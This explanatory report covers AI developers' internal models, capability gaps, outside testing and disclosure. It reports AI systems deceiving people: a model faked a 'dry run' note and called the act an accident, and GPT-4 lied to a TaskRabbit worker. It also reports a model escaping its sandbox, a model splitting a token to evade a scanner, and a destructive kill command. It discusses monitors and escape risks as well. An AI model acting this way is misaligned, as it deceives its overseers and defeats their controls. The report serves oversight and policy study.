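# Unreleased AI models: what developers disclose, and what outside researchers may see and publish under confidentiality agreements

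## Internal models, released models and the outsiders who see them first

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use new models internally before they sell them. Engineers may spend weeks writing code and running research with a model that nobody outside the company can try. The companies later release some of these models to the public, usually in an altered form, while others go only to a few chosen customers or are never released. Outsiders learn about the models through documents the developer publishes and through the access it gives a few researchers, who normally sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal defined confidential information.

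An internal model is one that a developer's staff can use but the public cannot. A released model is one that customers or the public can use. The term includes the model's safeguards and settings, since these change what a user can get out of the same underlying system. Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. The capability gap is the difference between what a developer's best internal model and its best released model can do at the same date. It widens while a strong model remains unreleased and narrows when that model is launched.

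### From checkpoint to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful model to follow because Anthropic documented it in detail without putting it on general sale. In April 2026, the company published a system card for it, a document describing a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Developers usually publish one when they release a model, and this *System Card* (2026) was Anthropic's first for a model without a general commercial launch.

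Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. In this case the text came from public web pages, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that behaves as the developer wants, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks. During training, engineers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Anthropic also made a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, so that testers could measure the model's abilities without it refusing requests.

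Anthropic had let staff use checkpoints of earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. Mythos Preview showed such strong abilities in training that the company delayed internal deployment of the first usable version for 24 hours. A small group had access meanwhile, and a team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen quick checks. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests from colleagues, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February.

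Using the model for real work then exposed problems that the checks had missed. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, in which the model took reckless shortcuts and at times tried to obscure what it had done. One early version, told to take only read-only actions, tried to post a comment on the code-hosting site GitHub with a command that would also have printed a false note calling it a dry run. When the system blocked the command, the model claimed it was an accident. Anthropic conceded that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally. Its monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of the model's outputs, and a day of testing seldom reveals behaviour that rare. In response, the company adjusted the model's training at several points during internal deployment.

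Outsiders also tested the model before release. An early checkpoint was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Testers also gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it found four of the five key insights. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found two. Because the testers had so little time for this work, Anthropic treated the results as a lower bound.

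The release decision came on 7 April, six weeks after staff received the first version. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic gave it only to partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive use. The company said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, had not required this restriction, so an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy alone.

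A developer can also intervene earlier, and OpenAI did so more than once in the summer of 2026. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who had limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, worked on the model's alignment and then restored limited access. In August, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI also paused training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment and a longer hold on the largest planned run.

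OpenAI was then preparing to launch GPT-6 Astra, which came out late and in a restricted form. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while engineers strengthened the safeguards, and that it planned to open the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first.

Developers routinely abandon checkpoints. For example, later versions of Mythos Preview replaced the ones behind the worst incidents. A developer can also drop a whole model before release, which is when it would usually publish a system card.

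### Why the tested, internal and shipped versions differ

Outside testers, employees and customers may use the same name for different versions of a model. One reason is that careful tests with human experts take longer than the interval between checkpoints, so they run on an older checkpoint. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemistry red-team a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint, which means they deliberately tried to get harmful help from it. The company concluded from automated test scores that this checkpoint had abilities similar to those of the final model. That inference is reasonable for knowledge of biology but would be weak for conduct, because conduct changed a good deal between versions.

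Further training can make a released model more capable than the version outsiders tested. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the final GPT-4 had a longer context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better problem-solving than the versions its outside evaluators had used. Safeguards can also make the released model refuse requests that an earlier version would answer. When OpenAI's testers asked how to kill as many people as possible for one dollar, the early GPT-4 began to answer and the launch version refused. Outsiders who test an early version may therefore find it less capable than the released product and more likely to answer harmful requests.

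Some safeguards sit outside the model and vary from customer to customer. Anthropic, for example, ran classifiers, which are programs that scan exchanges for signs of misuse, on Mythos Preview without letting them block the vetted partners. It planned to have them block prohibited uses in models for general release. Most customers could not buy the system behind OpenAI's results for Astra on a test of exploit-writing. OpenAI noted beneath the results that they reflected access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for cyber defenders, and not the default configuration.

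Employees connect a model to tools, credentials and internal networks that tests rarely reproduce. Anthropic admitted that its automated audits struggled to imitate long sessions on network-connected computers, where the worst incidents had occurred. Staff may also be able to read more of what a model produces. Most current models write out a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes the answer, and developers often hide it from customers. OpenAI uses monitoring systems to check this text for signs of unauthorised behaviour. A tester who sees only what customers see must judge the model by its answers and actions.

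Which version an outsider should test depends on the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, said in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that open-ended outside tests are most valuable on representative models, either already deployed or about to be, because the findings then reflect real-world capabilities. This is sound advice when the danger comes from customers, but when it comes from the developer's own use of a model, the early and less polished versions matter most. An evaluator who receives only the release candidate starts testing after that exposure has begun. The Forum also acknowledges that a version with limited safety training may help reveal underlying capabilities.

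### Who gets early access, and what they want

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers let outsiders in to confirm that the company ran its tests properly, try different methods on the same question, or supply expertise the company lacks. The Forum also expects assessors to keep to confidentiality agreements and to receive "only the minimum information necessary", though outsiders have various aims and often want more than that.

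Nonprofit evaluators want to estimate dangerous capabilities independently and improve the methods for doing so. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) focuses on how well models work autonomously, including on AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Both are outside evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. Above all, they need agreements that leave them free to publish unwelcome results.

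Publication is often secondary for government institutes. They want early warning of threats to national security, and they can bring classified knowledge that a company lacks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to testers, including government organisations, for work on cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Benchmark makers write standard sets of problems and publish competing models' scores on them. Early access lets them report a result on the day a model is announced, using problems they have kept out of the training data. In December 2024 François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, reported that a high-compute configuration of OpenAI's o3, then unreleased, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of novel puzzles (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). Such a score can show that an unreleased model is unusually capable,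 but it is little evidence of how the model behaves with an employee's credentials.

Scientists get access to unreleased models as testers or as users with their own problems to solve. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited specialists in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. One tester connected the model to literature-search, molecule-search and purchasing tools and had it find purchasable alternatives to a known compound, a harmless leukaemia drug. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts had skewed the findings, since most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and many had academic or industry backgrounds.

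Selected customers mainly want early access to a model's capabilities. The partners that received Mythos Preview could look for security flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra also went first to a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers would get it within days. These customers see a model work on real systems, which few evaluators do, but they have no duty to tell the public what they find and may have commercial reasons not to.

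### Early practice, 2023 and 2024

The best-known early case of outside testing is GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting external experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, and gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit unconnected with ARC Prize. ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The team put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then examined whether this program could earn more money and set up further copies if given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language-model provider.

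In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the task as a whole. However, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* notes that ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version. A reliable judgement of the launched model would need both fine-tuning and access to that version, so ARC's finding applies only to the versions it tested.

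ARC Evals, now METR, also tested Anthropic's Claude before deployment in the first half of 2023. When outsiders began to call it an auditor, METR objected that it had audited neither model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, without the access a proper evaluation needs. The work was "all under NDA", and METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to deploy.

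A year later the practice had hardly spread. Public information in 2024 showed no special access for METR after those two projects, and only one recent case of a developer sharing a model before deployment with an organisation that specialised in testing for dangerous capabilities. In that case, Google DeepMind gave the UK's AI Safety Institute minimal access. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google DeepMind also paid independent groups to test a February 2024 checkpoint over several weeks and let them turn the safety filters down or off. Some groups worked full-time and others one to three days a week.

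Developers could point to red-teaming of this kind, but it was often much smaller in scale than a specialist evaluation. A red-teamer might spend about ten hours probing a model by hand, while a dedicated organisation could spend thousands of hours preparing a set of tests. The effort required of developers partly explains the slow start. Anthropic said its collaboration with METR had required significant science and engineering support on its side. Access has since deepened, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk. A METR staff member has also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

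## How far internal models are ahead of released ones

The common claim that AI companies are "months ahead" of the public can refer to four situations. A company may have used a model for weeks before selling it (a time gap). It may have a stronger model than any it sells (a capability gap). It may run the model it sells with fewer safeguards, better tools or more computing power than customers get (a configuration gap). It may also have trained a model that it never sells.

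### Four gaps

The length of the gap between internal use and release depends on which dates are compared. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it in April 2026. But with the announcement, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. The AI Futures Notes blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* pointed out that the public still could not use the model four months after its first internal use.

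Governments can also lengthen a time gap. The same post listed US export controls that delayed Anthropic's Claude Fable and government restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July after a limited preview, according to its launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

Even at launch, a developer's newest public model may be less capable than one it keeps internal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was already holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, noted that the public would not get that model for months. In November 2026, OpenAI published a chart on which its next internal model scores better than GPT-6.2, which it had already released. Such evidence is rare because outsiders can seldom test both models, though METR has compared internal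 and public models directly.

Configuration gaps can exist on launch day and last as long as the product does. For example, customers using the default configuration of GPT-6 Astra could not have matched OpenAI's September 2026 exploit-writing results by waiting. If a developer also changes the model itself between publishing a score and launching the product, as OpenAI did with o3, the difference is not due to configuration alone.

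OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026 but decided not to release it. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By 17 November OpenAI's customers had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Willison (2026) compared with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The version numbers do not show whether OpenAI repaired the shelved model or replaced it. A company can also keep using a model internally after deciding not to release it.

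A model can also influence public products without going on sale. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for late 2024, then removed the date from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed two explanations. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped and that leading companies were disappointed with recent large training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that the model had performed well, and that Anthropic had used it to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for its earlier Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. If SemiAnalysis was right, customers received part of the larger model's ability through the smaller one.

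### Turning a time lag into capability

Time gaps are the easiest to date, and two common yardsticks can convert them into estimates of capability. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the rise in the best score at about 15 points a year, and an Epoch data insight of September 2026 put it at 14. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled human would need. A related measure, the horizon at 80% success, doubles about every 4.2 months according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), so four months is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time.

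For the index, the gain is the yearly rate multiplied by the lag in years. A lag of six weeks is 0.115 of a year, so the gain is 1.6 to 1.7 points. For the horizon, the growth factor is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. Six weeks is 1.38 months and the doubling time is four months, so the factor is 2^(1.38/4), or about 1.3.

The doubling time matters greatly over longer lags. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya quoted METR's earlier figure of roughly seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024. The table applies all three rates, with four months added because that was the minimum wait for public release of Mythos Preview.

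| Lag | Index gain at 14–15 points a year | Horizon growth, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.6–1.7 points | ×1.1 | ×1.3 | ×1.4 |
| Four months | 4.7–5 points | ×1.5 | ×2.0 | ×2.6 |
| Six months | 7–7.5 points | ×1.8 | ×2.8 | ×4.1 |

At the middle rate, the length of task that models can handle grows from two hours to about two and a half hours after six weeks and nearly six hours after six months.

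Benchmark results help show what index points mean. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists an index score of 146 for that small model, released in August 2025, and a best score of 173 for any model. GPT-5 mini solved 4% of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, while the highest score by any model was 96%. Six weeks of progress is about a sixteenth of the 27-point difference in index scores, and six months is about a quarter.

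A gain on the index does not show how much any one skill has improved. In Epoch AI's comparison, a Google DeepMind model with an index score of 145 solved 41% of the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and an xAI model at 147 solved 67%. A model that leads by 1.7 points on the index could therefore be far ahead at finding software flaws, for example, which might be what matters to an outsider worried about cyberattacks.

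The calculation also assumes that capability rises smoothly, but companies improve their best model in steps. The capability gap may be a whole model generation the day before a major launch and close to zero on launch day. An average rate over six weeks cannot capture a step like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Another assumption is that internal models improve at the same rate as released ones. If companies lengthen the interval between internal use and release, the public record understates how fast internal models are improving. Past rates of improvement may also be lower than the current one. OpenAI reported a steep acceleration in pretraining during 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

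Finally, Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training during those six weeks, so the model at the end of the lag differed from the one at the start. METR also considers horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These figures are best used as a rough check on claims about a typical lag, since estimating a particular internal model's lead requires measurements of that model.

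### OpenAI's perplexity data

OpenAI published one such measurement on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released scores for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards and acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where it stood. He wanted developers to adopt the measure as a common metric for safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score it, researchers take text that they kept out of its training and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

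log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(each actual token, given the tokens before it)

This quantity is also called the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is its exponential (Lambert, *Perplexity of a probability distribution*). Lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a good predictor lets a computer store likely tokens in fewer bits.

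The table lists OpenAI's published values with the abilities the company associates with them. The perplexities and probabilities are conversions that assume natural logarithms, and each probability is a geometric mean.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
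| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Model behind the mathematics results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems |
| Range that OpenAI expects to enter | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means the model assigns the actual text about three million times (e^15) the probability.

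The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read the chart as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Perplexity fell by a very large amount by GPT-6.2 and fell further with the next internal model, the last point on the chart. OpenAI therefore had an unreleased base model, the product of pretraining alone, that predicted this data better than the one behind its newest release.

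Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data and with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. He put this in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, launched in July. If he is right, the model behind the mathematics results was ahead of Sol's base by about 0.06, or three-quarters of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki described staff watching a single Slack thread as that model answered questions they had long thought about.

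It is harder to say how much of this lead customers would notice. Mint's *Explained* lists the limits that Pachocki acknowledged, and the most important is that perplexity does not measure progress outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. This fits the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when perplexity stayed flat but OpenAI's models improved a great deal, which thezvi attributes mostly to post-training and reasoning. A company could therefore have a large capability gap with no perplexity gap. The reverse may also happen for a while, if a better base model has not yet had the post-training that makes it useful.

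Perplexity is also only loosely linked to particular abilities. Models that predict text better tend to score better on benchmarks, but thezvi doubted that the fall in perplexity had caused the jump in mathematics, since many other things were improving over the same period. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki conceded that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

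The test data raise further doubts. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained on a larger share of code could gain on this test without improving equally at chemistry. OpenAI admitted that the sample was small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement.

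A change of tokenizer could produce such an artefact. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, for a total loss of 80, but one model's tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and the other's into 80. Their log-perplexities are then 0.80 and 1.00, although they predict the passage equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and thezvi was concerned that the chart might not correct for it. If the newer tokenizer fits more code into each token, the flat stretch after GPT-4 hides some real progress.

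For comparisons between companies, Suleyman proposes reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes and so removes the effect of the tokenizer. Companies would also need to use the same test data. These problems affect the drop in loss between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model less if OpenAI used the same tokenizer and data for both. The drop is therefore good evidence that a capability gap existed in November 2026. It does not show how large the gap is in terms of useful work, how the internal model behaves, or what OpenAI's staff let it do.

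### The dispute over delayed release

Safety researchers disagree about whether it is good for the most capable models to spend weeks or months inside the companies before release, partly because they worry about different dangers.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) set out the risks of internal use. Spies or criminals could steal the model's weights. Employees could misuse a powerful model in secret. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. If staff have already been using the model, a safety test shortly before launch comes too late for all of these risks. Theft remains possible even if the company stops using the model, because the weights still exist.

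Supporters of delay add that the interval can be useful. Delaney and Acharya called it an "adaptation buffer" during which security firms could use an internal model to find and patch flaws before attackers have an equivalent. Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos Preview is an example.

These two arguments are less closely connected than they appear. Delaying a launch addresses misuse by customers and other outsiders, but not the risks from a model that is already running inside the company. For those internal risks, METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, protect the weights, monitor how staff and agents use the model, and disclose their policies and any dangerous capabilities. It did not propose a later launch as the remedy.

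In a post on AI Futures Notes, the blog of the group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, one author tentatively recommends against delaying a model's release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. The post expresses only that author's views, and it concerns a future in which AI does the research that produces its successors. If a company uses a model internally to build a stronger one, and the first model has the wrong goals or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals on. By the time the company considers releasing the successor, that model may be able to appear safe in tests, influence the decision or escape, so the author argues for intervening before the internal use. The author also argues that delaying the launch leaves the public and most of government unaware of what AI can do, concentrates power in the company and withholds tools that could help with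 safety research.

The first premise, that AI will direct its own improvement, is still largely a forecast. OpenAI attributed its faster pretraining progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal. The company also said that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

Delaying a release widens the capability gap only if the company keeps improving its internal models. If the index's past trend continues, another six months would add about 7 points. The gap grows much less if the company also stops training, so OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 does not raise the same objection as a late launch alone. If another company releases an equally strong model, the public gets that capability anyway, and the delay mostly hurts the company that waited.

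The claim that society reacts better to a model it can use has the least evidence. The author supports it with the *AI 2027* scenario and a guess that giving access only to selected partners misses most of the benefits. Developers could provide some of those benefits by publishing information without releasing the model. Anthropic used its system card for Mythos Preview to warn the public about the model's abilities, and OpenAI published a chart that revealed a stronger internal model. But such documents can only cover what the developer has found. Anthropic's checks missed problems that appeared once employees gave the model real work, and a much larger public would presumably find more.

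The author considers the risk of catastrophic misuse quite low for models at the level of Mythos Preview, and concludes that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos Preview soon after training. This sets a high bar for delay, because a model with Mythos Preview's hacking abilities could do expensive damage without threatening a global catastrophe. The author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, and that it may be justified for the first models with a real potential for catastrophic misuse.

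The buffer works only if defenders have access to the model and enough time to install their fixes, and if no rival or thief puts an equivalent in attackers' hands first. Delaney and Acharya warn that a foreign state that wants to reach the leading edge would have to steal a model while it is still internal, so a longer delay gives thieves more time. They also point out that companies have a commercial reason to keep a model to themselves if it speeds up their own research. An outsider cannot tell from a delay alone whether the company is acting out of caution or for competitive reasons.

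Release has a comparable downside, which AI Futures Notes calls plausibly the largest. Competitors could use the model for their own AI research or train their systems on its answers, which would speed up everyone's progress towards dangerous capabilities. The author thinks the benefits of release outweigh this, and suggests that safeguards could block some uses in frontier AI research.

In a footnote, the author goes further and proposes that companies release models nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that purpose. One objection is that a company learns how a model behaves by using it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview before using it internally, customers would have encountered its reckless early versions. The author proposes starting in settings with lower stakes than AI research, which would still let companies learn but reduce the damage an untested model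 could do.

A short delay before release is easiest to justify when the main danger is attack by outsiders and many defenders can use the model in the meantime. When the danger comes from the model's role in building its successor, the developer has to restrict that work, because it can continue while the launch is postponed.

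## What developers publish about models they have not released

A developer can tell the public about an internal model without releasing it or letting outsiders test it, as OpenAI did with its perplexity chart. California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies what the public should learn. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which lists fifteen questions for developers to answer.

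### Fifteen questions in four categories

The questions apply to any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. A model that customers can also buy is included if it does this work, because a flaw it puts into training code does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

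On capabilities, developers would explain how their internal models relate to public ones and how they differ in ability. They would also publish scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and the share of inference (the computing used to run models) that goes to internal models. Outsiders could then notice a sudden jump, and infer from a model's family what safety training it had probably received. But the same facts could alert competitors to a new pretraining run or lead them to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest disclosing a model's family to auditors and regulators first, and to the public a little later. Developers could publish summaries of their computing figures and keep the raw totals confidential. The benchmarks are a weak point because they are hard to run reliably and the best models may be close to the maximum score on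 some of them.

Questions about usage cover the tasks a model does, how long it works without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The answers help outsiders estimate how far an error or sabotage could spread. Developers may worry about revealing how they work, or about the reaction if they admit to little human oversight. Under the proposed compromise, developers would name the broad kinds of task in public and give details of autonomy and specific pipelines to trusted third parties. This protects trade secrets, but regulators may still object to what they learn.

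The framework divides safety mitigations into alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations. A company can usually describe its alignment training without exposing a weakness, but a detailed account of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade it. Developers would therefore publish a general description of their safeguards and send the specifics to trusted reviewers through secure channels. They would also report whether they had tried to defeat their own safeguards and how their models scored on tests for misalignment. Outside experts can use such details to find flaws, as METR's researcher did during his three weeks of testing at Anthropic.

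The governance questions cover which uses the company prohibits, who has access, how staff can report problems, and how often the company reviews its rules. Outsiders need the answers to judge whether a few insiders could misuse a powerful model. But a company may examine itself less closely if it has to publish what it finds, and it may point to a competitor's weaker rules to justify its own. Charnock and colleagues would again keep sensitive details out of the public version, and they expect companies to be more open with reviewers if the reviews are confidential.

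If fifteen answers are too many, they would start with four:

- the concerning behaviours a developer monitors, and its planned responses
- the ways in which internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- the safety mitigations in place
- the proportion of training-pipeline changes that human experts review, and how they do it

The last figure might go only to regulators, because it could reveal gaps in oversight. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. A separate periodic report works better here than a system card, which can miss models that developers use for research for months but never turn into products. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a more specific trigger: a developer should update its report when a change invalidates its last safety case,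 the argument and evidence that its use of the model is safe enough.

The main weakness of a developer's report on an unreleased model is that outsiders cannot verify it without access to the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold their published statements against them. But that threat deters developers only if contrary evidence gets out, and most evidence about an internal model stays inside the company.

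### OpenAI's account of a long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a model that had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI described the model's misbehaviour in a post on 20 July, and outsiders can check part of one incident.

During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a pull request, a proposed code change, on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block external access, and then opened pull request 287 on the public site. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record submissions cite it, one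 of them by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. These public records confirm that the method got out and that it worked, but not OpenAI's account of how the model escaped.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner stopped it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rebuilt it while the program ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

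OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the misses were all of low severity. It did not give counts or rates, name the model, or say when the pause took place. It described some of the misses, so readers can partly judge whether "low severity" is accurate. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine if the command had not timed out.

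In its July post, OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. That month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to an internal-only research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". The models in that incident ran with reduced safeguards, so both statements can be true. But someone who read only the July post would have thought OpenAI's internal models were better contained than they were.

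### Anthropic's risk reports and research index

Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports, which make a case for how large the risks from its models are. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its security controls and deployment safeguards as well as its models. This schedule lets Anthropic report on a model that never gets a system card.

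In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used it heavily and saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi quoted the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", which does not quantify the difference.

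Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Outsiders cannot test a verbal rating like this, but they can ask what evidence led Anthropic to change it.

The same August report contained a more precise admission about Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers had not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing failure, but only someone with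 access to Anthropic's logs could check whether the account is complete.

Anthropic's most quantitative disclosure is its R&D Automation Index, a prototype it published in September 2026. Anthropic had argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside developers. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

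Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. On the public scale Anthropic used, more than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or AL4, and none of the work measured was rated AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on unpublished internal records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can follow the trend but can't rate the same work themselves. The ratings could also shift if staff changed how they document their work.

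Anthropic also published figures on oversight. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. In August, the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system, which examines activity afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a human. The figures show how much Anthropic relies on automated review, but not how much harmful activity both systems missed. A low blocking rate could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was weak.

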